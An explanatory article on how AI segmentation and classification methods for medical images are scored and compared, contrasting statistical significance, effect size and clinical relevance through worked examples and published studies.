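# Clinical and statistical significance in comparisons of AI methods for medical images

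## From image to treatment: what AI methods produce and how they are scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now read many kinds of medical image. A program takes a scan and returns an outline of a tumour or organ, a measurement, a mark where something looks abnormal, or a probability of disease. Researchers who build a new program usually compare it with an older one on the same scans. Suppose two programs outline the same brain tumours on MRI. The researchers score each outline by its overlap with an expert's outline, using the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The older program averages 0.89 and the newer one 0.90, so the researchers call the newer program better.

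The example is invented, but its numbers are typical. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a large and selective conference on medical image computing. More than 80 percent claimed that a new method beat the existing ones. Among the papers on segmentation (drawing outlines, or contours), 95 percent used the Dice score. In these papers, the median gap between the best method and the runner-up was 0.01, and the median test set held 62 images. Only one in ten included a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large between two equally good methods. The example's scores are also typical. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026) found 61 studies that reported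 a Dice score, with a mean of 0.893 and a median of 0.908.

### From the scan to the patient

A contour helps a patient only through what a doctor does with it. Surgeons use brain tumour contours to plan how much tissue to remove, radiotherapists use them to aim the beam, and oncologists compare them from one scan to the next to judge whether a treatment is working. The program produces the contour from the image, the doctor uses it to make a decision, and that decision affects whether the tumour grows back, what damage the treatment does, and how long the patient lives.

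Other kinds of output also affect patients' care. A measurement of tumour volume can lead a doctor to stop a drug, a mark on a mammogram can bring a woman back for a biopsy, and a probability of cancer can determine how extensive an operation will be.

A better output doesn't guarantee a better decision. An oncologist who corrects every contour by hand may end up with the same treatment plan whichever program drew the first draft. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, by Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, also points out that a small error can be critical in one application and negligible in another.

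In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury published a scheme for sorting radiology studies by how far along this chain they reach. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues applied an adapted version to the published evidence on 173 AI products with European certification.

| Level | What a study at this level examines | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the software works technically and looks usable in a clinic | Reproducibility, error rate, correlation with other methods |
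| 2 | How accurate the output is when the software works alone | Dice score, sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
| 3 | Whether doctors diagnose better with it | Radiologists' performance with and without AI |
| 4 | Whether it changes how doctors manage patients | Effect on treatment or follow-up examinations |
| 5 | Whether patients fare better | Quality of life, illness, survival |
| 6 | Whether it is worth its cost to society | Costs, quality-adjusted life years |

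Most studies evaluate only the output of an AI method. Of the 421 papers that Antonissen and colleagues added in their 2023 update, 57 percent measured accuracy at level 2, and about 24 percent reached any of levels 3 to 6. The share at these higher levels was 22 percent in 2020, so it changed little while the literature grew a lot. These papers cover products on the market, whose makers have a commercial reason to show a benefit. Research prototypes presented at conferences usually have less evidence to support them.

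A more recent review found even less about patients. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, collected 21 studies that compared AI with human readers, and none of them assessed patient outcomes. (The review admitted only studies with a measure of accuracy or efficiency, which tilts the sample somewhat.)

Researchers have sensible reasons to score only a method's output. Scoring contours takes stored scans and some computing time, whereas studying treatment decisions and outcomes often requires hospital records and long follow-up, as Anastasio (2026) notes in *Beyond Algorithms*. An output score can also be a fair stand-in for clinical benefit. Anastasio accepts that when a program only flags scans for quick human review, better accuracy can bring faster work and possibly better outcomes. But when the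 score is only loosely connected to the clinical decision, a method can score higher without improving anyone's care.

### Scoring a contour

A scan is a grid of small boxes called voxels (pixels, in a flat image), and drawing a contour amounts to labelling each voxel as tumour or not tumour. If A is the set of voxels inside the program's contour and B the set inside the expert's, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

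The Dice score is twice the volume shared by two contours, divided by the sum of their volumes. If the expert's contour and the program's contour each enclose 50 cm³, and 45 cm³ lies inside both, the score is 90/100, or 0.90. With 44.5 cm³ in common, it would be 0.89. On a tumour of this size, the 0.01 gap between the two invented programs is therefore half a cubic centimetre of overlap.

The Dice formula leaves out the voxels that both contours exclude, because counting them can give a poor outline a high score. If a tumour fills 4 percent of a scan, a program that outlines nothing labels 96 percent of the voxels correctly but has a Dice score of 0.

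The Dice score can't show where the errors lie. Suppose a program's contour of the same 50 cm³ tumour sits entirely inside the expert's and captures 41 cm³ of it, giving a Dice score of 0.90. The missing 9 cm³ might be a rind about 1.5 mm deep all the way round a ball-shaped tumour, or a single lump about 2.5 cm across, which would worry a radiotherapist far more.

For this reason many papers also report a distance. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either contour's boundary to the nearest point on the other boundary. One stray voxel far from the tumour can set that maximum, so researchers commonly use the 95th percentile of these distances instead, calculating it in each direction and reporting the larger value. The result is in millimetres or centimetres, and smaller is better. In the example above, the distance is about 1.5 mm for the rind and more than 2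 cm for the missed lump. However, a thin but real extension of the tumour can fall within the 5 percent of points that the percentile calculation discards.

Heggebø, Hellebust and colleagues (2026), in *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial*, used both the Dice score and a distance measure to compare contours between hospitals. They added the distance because large volumes tend to get high Dice scores even when experts' contours differ widely.

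The distance also depends on the software used to compute it. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, ran 11 open-source tools on identical pairs of contours. Some tools take the 95th percentile in each direction and keep the larger value, others pool all the distances first, and one averages the two directions. One ignores the physical size of the voxels. For the plain Hausdorff distance, the results differed by more than 100 mm in the worst cases. Switching tools could produce a statistically significant "improvement" with no change to the contours, so comparing distances between papers is risky unless they used the same software.

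### Scoring a detection or a diagnosis

When the output is a yes or no about a whole patient, the usual measures are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program does not flag. For example, a program might read 1,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with cancer. If it flags 90 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 720/900, or 0.80.

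Most programs, however, return a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a scan counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number, which is 1 for a perfect program and 0.5 for guessing.

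The AUC can also be understood more intuitively as the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). If three patients with cancer score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.2, the patient with cancer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

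The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a program can have an excellent AUC and still give terrible advice. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women, and a common recommendation is to perform more extensive surgery when the estimate reaches 10 percent. If every estimate were divided by 100, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but no woman would reach 10 percent, not even one who almost certainly has cancer. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful.

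### The reference contour and the people who draw it

Each of these scores compares a method's output with a right answer. For a diagnosis, a tissue sample can often provide that answer. A tumour's outline rarely has an equivalent, so researchers use a reference contour drawn by one or more experts. This reference has errors of its own, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an approximation of a truth that is typically unknown.

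The PRO-GLIO trial shows how much specialists' outlines can differ. The trial compares proton with photon radiotherapy for certain gliomas, a type of brain tumour, at 12 centres in Norway and Sweden. Before enrolling patients, each centre's specialists had to outline one practice case and could outline a second. Five experts first made the reference. Each outlined the tumour alone, then they met and went through the scans slice by slice until they agreed.

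Specialists from ten other centres outlined the first case under the same written protocol. Their contours of the visible tumour ranged from 24 to 75 cm³, and their Dice scores against the reference ranged from 0.47 to 0.97 (median 0.85). In the second case the volumes ranged from 27 to 124 cm³. Two patients are too few to show how much specialists disagree in general, and both had already had surgery, which may well make the remaining tumour harder to trace. But the disagreement was among specialists at the centres that treat this disease in the two countries.

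Experts outline gliomas differently partly because these tumours spread diffusely into the surrounding brain, so there may be no sharp edge to find. Reader variation, the amount by which experts differ on the same image, therefore depends on the tumour. For *ReMIND*, a public collection of brain tumour scans, two research fellows independently outlined ten tumours. They agreed at a Dice score of 0.92 on tumours that take up contrast dye and show a bright boundary, and at 0.86 on tumours that do not.

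Agreement between human raters also depends on the region. *Segmentation of pre- and posttreatment diffuse glioma tissue subregions including resection cavities* reports mean agreement of 0.91 for the whole lesion and 0.78 for the tumour core. The median for the core was 0.92, so the raters agreed closely on most patients and very poorly on a few. Brak and colleagues give a lower range for the whole tumour, 0.74 to 0.85, and report that one expert outlining the same tumour twice varies by about 20 percent. These figures come from different patients, raters and instructions, so a single number for reader variation in brain tumours would be misleading.

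Kocak and colleagues therefore advise interpreting a Dice score relative to how closely human readers agree with each other on the same task. A score of 0.7 may be excellent for a complex, variable structure but mediocre for a simple one. If a different expert had drawn the reference contours, the averages for the two invented programs would both change, possibly by different amounts.

When researchers report 0.90 against 0.89 and call the newer program better, the difference might be an accident of which patients were in the test set. If it is real, someone still has to work out how big it is in terms that are meaningful in a hospital, such as millimetres of boundary error or numbers of patients. The hardest question is whether the difference is clinically significant, meaning large enough to change a patient's outcome or treatment, such as the choice of operation, radiation plan or drug.

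## Statistical significance: evidence that a difference is not zero

Suppose the invented comparison used 62 patients, the median for segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023. Those patients are a sample of everyone whose tumour the two programs might outline. With a different 62 patients, both averages would have been slightly different, and the gap of 0.01 might have been 0.02, zero, or in favour of the older program.

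### The paired t-test

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the two programs would have the same average Dice score if researchers could run them on every such patient. Because both programs outlined the same 62 tumours, the researchers can subtract one score from the other for each patient and analyse the 62 differences. Some tumours are hard for any program to outline, and the subtraction removes much of the effect of that shared difficulty on the scores.

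A paired t-test compares the average of these differences with its standard error, the amount by which that average would typically vary from one sample of patients to the next:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary between patients) and $n$ is the number of patients. Suppose $s_d$ is 0.06, six times the average gain. If the differences follow a bell curve, the newer program does worse on about 43 percent of patients.

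With 62 patients, the standard error is 0.06/√62, or 0.0076, and t is 1.31. If the null hypothesis were true, about 19 percent of samples would give a t at least that far from zero in either direction. This proportion is the p-value, 0.19. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this result is not significant.

Now suppose the researchers test 620 patients and find the same average gain and the same spread.

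| | 62 patients | 620 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in Dice score | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard error | 0.0076 | 0.0024 |
| t | 1.31 | 4.15 |
| p | 0.19 | below 0.001 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | −0.005 to 0.025 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

The gain is identical in both columns. Only the evidence that it differs from zero has changed, because t grows with the square root of the number of patients. (It equals the standardised effect size, here 0.01/0.06, multiplied by √n.)

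The last row of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gains compatible with the data. It extends about two standard errors either side of the observed gain. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual meaning of "95%": if researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An interval for the gain excludes zero exactly when the matching t-test gives a p-value below 0.05, but it also shows how large the gain might be. With 62 patients, the newer program could be anywhere from slightly worse than the older one to 0.025 better. The non-significant result is therefore not evidence that the programs are equally good, which would require an equivalence test.

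Calculated 95 percent confidence intervals may not contain the true value 95 percent of the time. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested this by simulation in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They fitted a distribution to the scores of each of 19 programs on each of 12 segmentation tasks and treated it as the truth. Then they drew 10,000 artificial test sets at each of several sizes and counted how often the interval contained the known average. They did the same for classification (sorting images into categories), and found that a reliable interval can require anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the score and on how researchers average it. The mean Dice score is one of the easier scores to calculate a reliable interval for. For brain MRI, El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain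 MRI Segmentation*, found that the simple formula gave nearly the same intervals as the bootstrap, a slower method that resamples the test set thousands of times.

### What a p-value does not measure

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two programs are equally good, so a p-value of 0.19 doesn't mean there is a 19 percent chance that they are.

That probability depends on how often new methods really are better. Suppose 1,000 teams each test a new method, 100 of the methods are real improvements, and the tests detect 80 of these. Of the 900 methods that make no difference, 5 percent, or 45, will give p below 0.05 by chance, and in about half of those the new method will be ahead. That makes roughly 80 true gains and 22 false ones, so more than a fifth of the significant gains are false.

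Di Leo and Sardanelli (2020), in *Statistical significance*, summarize the American Statistical Association's warnings about this and other mistakes. One is against drawing conclusions about practical importance from statistical significance or the lack of it. The paper also traces the 0.05 threshold to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who found it convenient because it corresponds to a deviation of about two standard errors. For Fisher, passing it meant roughly that the experiment was worth repeating.

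Some statisticians would drop the threshold, and others would lower it to 0.005. Di Leo and Sardanelli want to keep it for clinical research, because a regulator must either license a drug or not, and because the lower threshold would require about 70 percent more participants in a typical trial. Their argument seems reasonable for a trial that leads to a yes-or-no decision. It is weaker for a paper that compares two segmentation programs, because no decision follows and the authors could report the confidence interval instead. Authors rarely do this. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou and colleagues found confidence intervals in one of 221 segmentation papers.

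### The Wilcoxon test

Differences in Dice score are often lopsided. If one program misses a tumour completely, that patient can contribute a difference of 0.9 and shift the average noticeably. Many researchers therefore use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks.

Five patients might have differences of +0.03, +0.01, −0.02, +0.05 and +0.04. Their ranks by size, ignoring sign, are 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4. The ranks of the gains add up to 13, and the only loss has rank 2. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so all 32 possible patterns of signs are equally likely. Six of them are at least as one-sided as this one, so p is 6/32, or 0.19. If all five differences were gains, p would still be 2/32, or 0.06.

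Because it works on ranks, the Wilcoxon test mostly measures how consistently one program beats the other. Some results in Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Camyla*, show how far this can drift from the size of the gain. Camyla is an AI system that designs segmentation methods, tests them and writes the papers without human help. Over two runs on 31 datasets, Gao and colleagues counted 40 experiments as wins over the best existing method, and ran Wilcoxon tests on all 40. Three of them are:

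| Images | Number tested | Change in mean Dice score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina | 8 | +0.105 | 0.195 |
| Dental X-rays | 170 | +0.0067 | below 0.000001 |
| Bone X-rays | 374 | −0.0003 | 0.00008 |

The largest gain is the only one that isn't significant, because eight images are too few. The difference on the bone X-rays was highly significant even though the average essentially didn't change. Presumably most images shifted slightly in one direction and a few shifted a long way in the other. The result still counted as a win because a tie on the Dice score went to the method with the smaller boundary distance.

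### Why the correlation between two methods matters

The spread of the paired differences depends on how closely the two programs' scores move together:

$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B$$

In this formula, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of each program's scores across patients, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. When both programs do well and badly on the same patients, $r$ is close to 1, and the differences between their scores vary little, so a modest gain is easy to detect. When $r$ is low, the differences vary more, and the same gain is hard to distinguish from that variation.

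Papers almost never report $r$. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition that tested 19 methods on the same ten tasks. They found a median of 0.67, with the middle half of the values between 0.44 and 0.82. The table below applies these values to two programs whose scores each have a standard deviation of 0.08.

| Correlation r | Spread of the differences | t with 62 patients | Patients at which a gain of 0.01 becomes significant |
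|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.113 | 0.70 | about 495 |
| 0.44 | 0.085 | 0.93 | about 280 |
| 0.67 | 0.065 | 1.21 | about 165 |
| 0.82 | 0.048 | 1.64 | about 90 |

The 0.08 is realistic for the running example. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the spread of Dice scores from their mean. For means of 0.89 and 0.90, the curve gives 0.086 and 0.080. With these spreads, the assumed $s_d$ of 0.06 corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.7 between the two methods' scores, which is ordinary.

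Individual tasks can be far from the curve, however. El Jurdi and colleagues trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, on two brain MRI tasks. The Dice scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03 for the hippocampus, a small structure with a fairly regular shape, and about 0.12 for the swelling around brain tumours. If two programs' scores have a correlation of 0.67 and their means differ by 0.01 on 62 patients, p is about 0.002 with the hippocampus's standard deviation and about 0.4 with the swelling's. The gain and the number of patients are therefore not enough to tell whether a result is significant.

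Because of the same correlation, it is a mistake to compare two programs by their separate intervals. With 200 patients, the interval for the newer program's average would run from 0.889 to 0.911, which includes the older program's average of 0.89, yet the paired test gives p of about 0.02. Christodoulou and colleagues reported in 2024 that the runner-up's average fell inside the winner's interval in about 65 percent of the 77 papers they could check. That is a good reason to doubt the precision of the published averages, but it doesn't show how many of the gains were non-significant.

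### How many published gains could be noise

A year later, the review of 347 MICCAI papers made the paired calculation. Its 126 classification papers had a median test set of 500 images and, like the segmentation papers, a median gain of 0.01, here in accuracy, the share of images a program labels correctly. Only 13 percent of the classification papers ran any significance test, compared with one in ten of the segmentation papers.

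Christodoulou and colleagues therefore used each paper's reported figures to estimate the "probability of a false claim", their term for the probability that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the first. The calculation is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior view of how the methods might compare, in this case one that favours neither, and updates it with the data. For segmentation, the result is numerically the same as a one-sided p-value, but it is a probability about the methods themselves, which a p-value is not. In the running example, it is about 10 percent with 62 patients and practically zero with 620. It cannot exceed 50 percent, because the first-ranked method performed better in the observed data.

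The probability was above 5 percent in 53 percent of the segmentation papers and 86 percent of the classification papers. It was above 30 percent in 25 percent of the segmentation papers and 58 percent of the classification papers.

The evidence for 86 percent of the claims misses the usual standard, but that doesn't mean those claims are false. The shares come only from the 131 segmentation and 43 classification papers that gave enough figures. Since papers seldom report standard deviations or correlations, Christodoulou and colleagues had to fill in typical values. They got broadly the same results when they repeated the analysis with high and low values for both, so the conclusion probably holds even though the exact percentages are uncertain.

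Classification did worse despite having eight times as many images because each image is scored only as right or wrong, whereas a Dice score is graded. On 500 images, a gain of 0.01 in accuracy is five more correct answers. Suppose the newer program is right on 25 images that the older one gets wrong, and the older one is right on 20 that the newer one gets wrong. A fair coin tossed 45 times gives a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

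Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that, to support a gain of 0.01, a typical classification paper would need a test set at least 8 times larger (about 4,000 images) and a typical segmentation paper one 10 times larger (about 620). The running example needs far fewer than 620 patients because its two programs have high and fairly steady scores. Scores in a typical segmentation paper vary much more, with a spread of about 0.2 for each method by one reconstruction, so 620 images are only just enough. Anyone can do this calculation for a particular paper with *Claims Reloaded*, an online tool from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ). Researchers upload their scores for each case, and reviewers enter the published figures.

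### Training the same method again

The discussion so far concerns luck in the choice of patients, but training also involves luck. Training starts from random internal settings and goes through the images in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. If researchers train the same method on the same data with a different seed, they get a slightly different program.

In *Random effects during training*, Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg (2024) trained nnU-Net with 50 seeds on each of three tasks (brain tumours, the hippocampus and the heart). They compared the best seed with the others using paired t-tests and Wilcoxon tests on the Dice scores. With a single held-out test set, the best seed scored significantly higher than 0 to 76 percent of the others, depending on the task. With five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, the range was 10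 to 38 percent. Picking the best of 50 seeds is a severe test, but it resembles a team tuning its own method many times and training the competitor once.

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained five published methods 7 to 10 times each and used a bootstrap version of the paired test to compare runs of the same method. Since the method was the same in each comparison, about 5 percent should have come out significant, but 26 of 174 (15 percent) did. The best and worst runs differed by 0.019 in Dice score for the prostate, almost twice the gain in the running example, but by only 0.002 for the pancreas.

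The paired test correctly compares two finished programs. That is all a hospital needs when choosing between two products, since it will use those programs without retraining them. But most papers claim that a new *method* is better, and training each method once gives a sample of only one per method. Bosma and colleagues draw the same distinction.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, worked out what this does to the probability of a false claim. They add a term for each method's variation between seeds, $\delta$, to the squared standard error:

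$$SE^2 = \frac{s_d^2}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

Adding patients shrinks only the first of the three terms. Sanchez and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01, about the middle of the values in earlier retraining studies. With this value, the standard error in the running example can't fall below 0.014, which is larger than the gain. For 620 patients, t drops from 4.15 to 0.70, and p rises from below 0.001 to about 0.5. They conclude that a gain of about 0.01 remains doubtful however large the test set is, and that one can confidently claim a gain only if it exceeds 0.03.

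That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed $\delta$. Sanchez and colleagues say that their estimates come from datasets with a few hundred scans at most, and that variation between seeds may be smaller on larger test sets. For Bosma's pancreas method, $\delta$ was 0.001. With that value and 620 patients, the formula gives a t of 3.6, so the gain is still clearly significant.

Researchers can also reduce the extra terms by training each method several times and averaging the scores. With ten trainings of each method and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the running example would have a p of about 0.05 on 620 patients. The obstacle is computing time. Bosma and colleagues needed about 180 hours on a graphics processor to train one nnU-Net ensemble (a set of programs whose outputs are combined), and they estimate that a proper comparison takes 5 to 10 trainings of each method.

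Some papers now do this on a small scale. *Medical Image Segmentation based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss* (2026) compares two loss functions, the formulas that a program learns to minimize in training. In a single run, the new formula scored 0.0045 higher on MRI scans of the spleen. The paper then reports results from training with five seeds, with one test across patients and one across seeds. The new formula had the higher average in four of the five, and its scores varied much less between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.008, against 0.023 for the older formula). Five seeds are few, but a single run could not have shown this difference in variation.

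### Counting one patient many times

The formula for t also assumes that the $n$ cases are independent. An MRI scan is a stack of flat images, or slices, and neighbouring slices show nearly the same anatomy, so a program that does well on one will usually do well on the next. Slices from the same scan therefore can't be counted as independent cases, even if each is scored separately.

Suppose the researchers in the running example score ten slices from each of their 62 patients and find the same gain and spread across slices. Counting the 620 slices as independent cases gives t = 4.15 and p below 0.001, even though the researchers have tested no new patients. If the differences on slices from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 620 slices carry about as much information as 113 independent cases, and p is about 0.08.

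Gao and colleagues tested Camyla's three-dimensional results in this way. On one brain MRI dataset, they report a gain of 0.0136 over 1,242 slices, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The dataset has 70 scans, so if they held out a fifth for testing, as the counts for their two-dimensional images suggest, the slices came from about 14 scans. They acknowledge that neighbouring slices are correlated and say this may make the p-values "slightly liberal". With close to 90 slices from each scan, "slightly" looks like an understatement. The gain may well be real, but the p-value is no guide to how sure we should be of it. They defend the practice as standard in the field, which, if true, means that many other published p-values have the same flaw. Calculating one score for each patient and testing those scores would avoid the problem.

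Cases can also repeat unnoticed. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found that all 60 images in a widely used colonoscopy test set also appear in another test set for the same task. A method that does better on both sets has therefore partly been tested twice on the same images. They also removed 114 of the 647 images in their breast ultrasound data as near-duplicates.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a team tries 20 variants that make no difference and tests each one, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will reach p below 0.05. Gao and colleagues corrected for running 40 tests, and half of the 40 experiments stayed significant on at least one measure. But the correction doesn't cover the trials used to select each winner, and there were 30 of those for the retina photographs.

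### A gain that is noise and a gain that is trivial

A reported gain can be noise, meaning that the true difference is zero or negative and the patients or the random seed happened to favour the newer program. The gain in the invented example, measured on 62 patients, might be of this kind. More patients and more training runs would show whether it is. The tests in this section are meant to detect such gains.

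A gain can also be real but too small to matter. Adding patients then makes the result look more impressive, although the gain is no larger. If the true gain were 0.001, a tenth of the one in the example, about 14,000 patients would be enough to make it statistically significant, but it would amount to only 0.05 cm³ of overlap on a 50 cm³ tumour. Christodoulou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that with a large enough sample, any two models will differ significantly, even if the difference is clinically meaningless.

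Some researchers set a minimum gain to guard against this. Gao and colleagues counted a higher Dice score as a win on its own only if the gain exceeded 0.005. They chose that figure to exclude negligible fluctuations in the score, without reference to any treatment. The gain in the invented example would pass this threshold. With 620 patients, its interval runs from 0.005 to 0.015, so it is very unlikely to be noise, and on the 50 cm³ tumour it amounts to 0.25 to 0.75 cm³ of overlap.

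## Effect size: how large a difference is, and for whom

Patra and Jha (2026) warn in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that a huge study of a trivial effect can produce the same p-value as a small study of a large one, because a p-value also depends on the number of patients. An effect size measures the difference alone. Researchers can give it in the units of the score, in standard deviations, in physical units such as millimetres, or as a number of patients. In the running example, the first three are 0.01, 0.17 and about 0.13 mm. The fourth can't be calculated from the averages.

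### The raw difference

The raw difference is the gap in the original score, here 0.01 on the Dice scale. It is the easiest effect size to compare with other work on the same task, and it can keep a researcher from overstating a small p-value. Hossain, Khan and Sinthia (2026), in *3D-EMCAD*, tested their own decoder, the part of the network that builds the final outline, against four others on 369 patients. The five brain tumour programs were otherwise identical. One comparison gave p below 0.001, but the median difference per patient was 0.0033. They called this negligible, far below the variation between human raters, and claimed only that their decoder needs less computation for the same accuracy.

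Authors can make a gain sound bigger by stating it in relative terms. An increase from 0.89 to 0.90 can be reported as "9 percent less error", because the gap to a perfect score shrinks from 0.11 to 0.10.

The raw difference also depends on the size of the structure being outlined. In *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025) took expert outlines of 38 organs, muscles and vessels on MRI scans of 25 men and 25 women. They moved every boundary inward by 1 mm, then separately outward by 1 mm, and averaged the two Dice scores, so the error was the same for everyone. But women's organs are smaller on average, and their scores were about 0.03 lower for structures under 100 cm³ and 0.01 lower for medium-sized ones (p < 0.001 for both).

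This means that a gap of 0.01 between two groups of patients, or between two datasets, may be due only to differences in anatomy. It doesn't affect a paired comparison, because both programs outline the same tumours.

### The standardised difference

The standardised difference divides the average gain by the standard deviation of the paired differences:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

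In the running example, $d_z$ is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. Dividing t by the square root of the number of patients gives the same value with 62 patients (1.31/√62) and with 620 (4.15/√620), so adding patients doesn't inflate $d_z$. This is why *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), which compares methods on 200 breast CT cases, reports $d_z$ and the raw difference first.

However, $d_z$ depends heavily on how much the differences vary. In the two nnU-Net tasks described earlier, Dice scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 for the hippocampus and 0.12 for the swelling around tumours. If two programs' scores have a correlation of 0.67 and their averages differ by 0.01, $d_z$ is 0.41 for the hippocampus and 0.10 for the swelling. A test set of similar, easy tumours will usually produce a larger $d_z$ than a mixed one. *Has the Time Come to Stop Using the “Standardised Mean Difference”?*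 (Cuijpers, 2021) describes the same problem in clinical trials, where admitting only patients of similar severity can produce a larger standardised effect for the same improvement in points.

A very small gain can therefore have a moderate standardised size. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kujur (2026) added a correction step to a program that outlines white blood cells in microscope images. On 80 test images the Dice score rose by 0.0011, with a 95% interval of 0.0005 to 0.0018, which implies a $d_z$ of roughly 0.37. Compared with the running example, the raw gain is about a ninth as large, but the standardised gain is twice as large.

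Papers often label effect sizes as small, medium or large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, and *Adaptive Dual Residual U-Net with Attention Gate and Multiscale Spatial Attention Mechanisms* (2026) applies his scale to $d_z$ as a guide to the "practical impact" of a new segmentation method. Cohen offered the labels only for cases where a researcher has nothing better to go on, a caveat that *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* quotes from his 1988 book. He also meant them for studies of human behaviour, where people vary a lot. A paper on robot mapping, *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), reports values of 4.6 to 14.9 and attributes them to very low variation rather than large absolute differences.

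Effect size labels don't show whether a difference matters for care, because they don't take into account what the researchers measured. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls them arbitrary and gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with an effect of only 0.1. Cuijpers notes that an effect of 0.1 would be a breakthrough if the outcome were years of life, but trivial if it were knowledge about depression.

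The label given to an effect size can depend on which score is used, even within a single comparison. *Deep Learning-Based 3D and 2D Approaches for Skeletal Muscle Segmentation* compares two programs that outline muscle on CT. The gain in Dice score had a "medium" effect size of 0.54 (p = 0.00026). For the two measures of boundary distance, the effect sizes were below 0.1 and the differences were not significant.

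### From Dice score to millimetres

A doctor can judge a distance more easily than a Dice score, and for a roughly round tumour the conversion is short. Rearranging the Dice formula gives

$$1 - \text{Dice} = \frac{|A| + |B| - 2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The top line is the volume that lies inside one contour but outside the other. If the contours nearly agree, this volume is a thin layer along the tumour's surface. Its volume is about the surface area $S$ times the mean boundary error $d$, the average distance between the two contours. Each contour encloses about the tumour's volume $V$, so the bottom line is about $2V$. For a sphere of radius $r$, $S$ is $4\pi r^2$ and $V$ is $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3$, which gives

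$$1 - \text{Dice} \approx \frac{S\,d}{2V} = \frac{3d}{2r}$$

The mean boundary error is $d \approx 2r(1 - \text{Dice})/3$, where $r$ is the tumour's radius. For a radius of 20 mm, a Dice score of 0.89 corresponds to an error of 1.47 mm and a score of 0.90 to 1.33 mm. The newer program's contour is therefore about 0.13 mm closer to the expert's on average.

The brain scans that Hossain and colleagues used have voxels 1 mm wide, so 0.13 mm is about an eighth of a voxel. Because each voxel is either inside a contour or outside it, a difference of 0.13 mm means that roughly one boundary point in eight moves by a whole voxel and the others stay where they were. Many scans are coarser, and Häntze and colleagues point out that with slices 3 mm thick, even a 1 mm error isn't possible.

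The radius in the formula is the reason the same gain means a different distance in a small lesion:

| Tumour radius | Volume | Dice score with a mean error of 1 mm | Distance equal to a gain of 0.01 | 1 mm voxels corrected by a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.5 cm³ | 0.70 | 0.03 mm | about 10 |
| 10 mm | 4.2 cm³ | 0.85 | 0.07 mm | about 80 |
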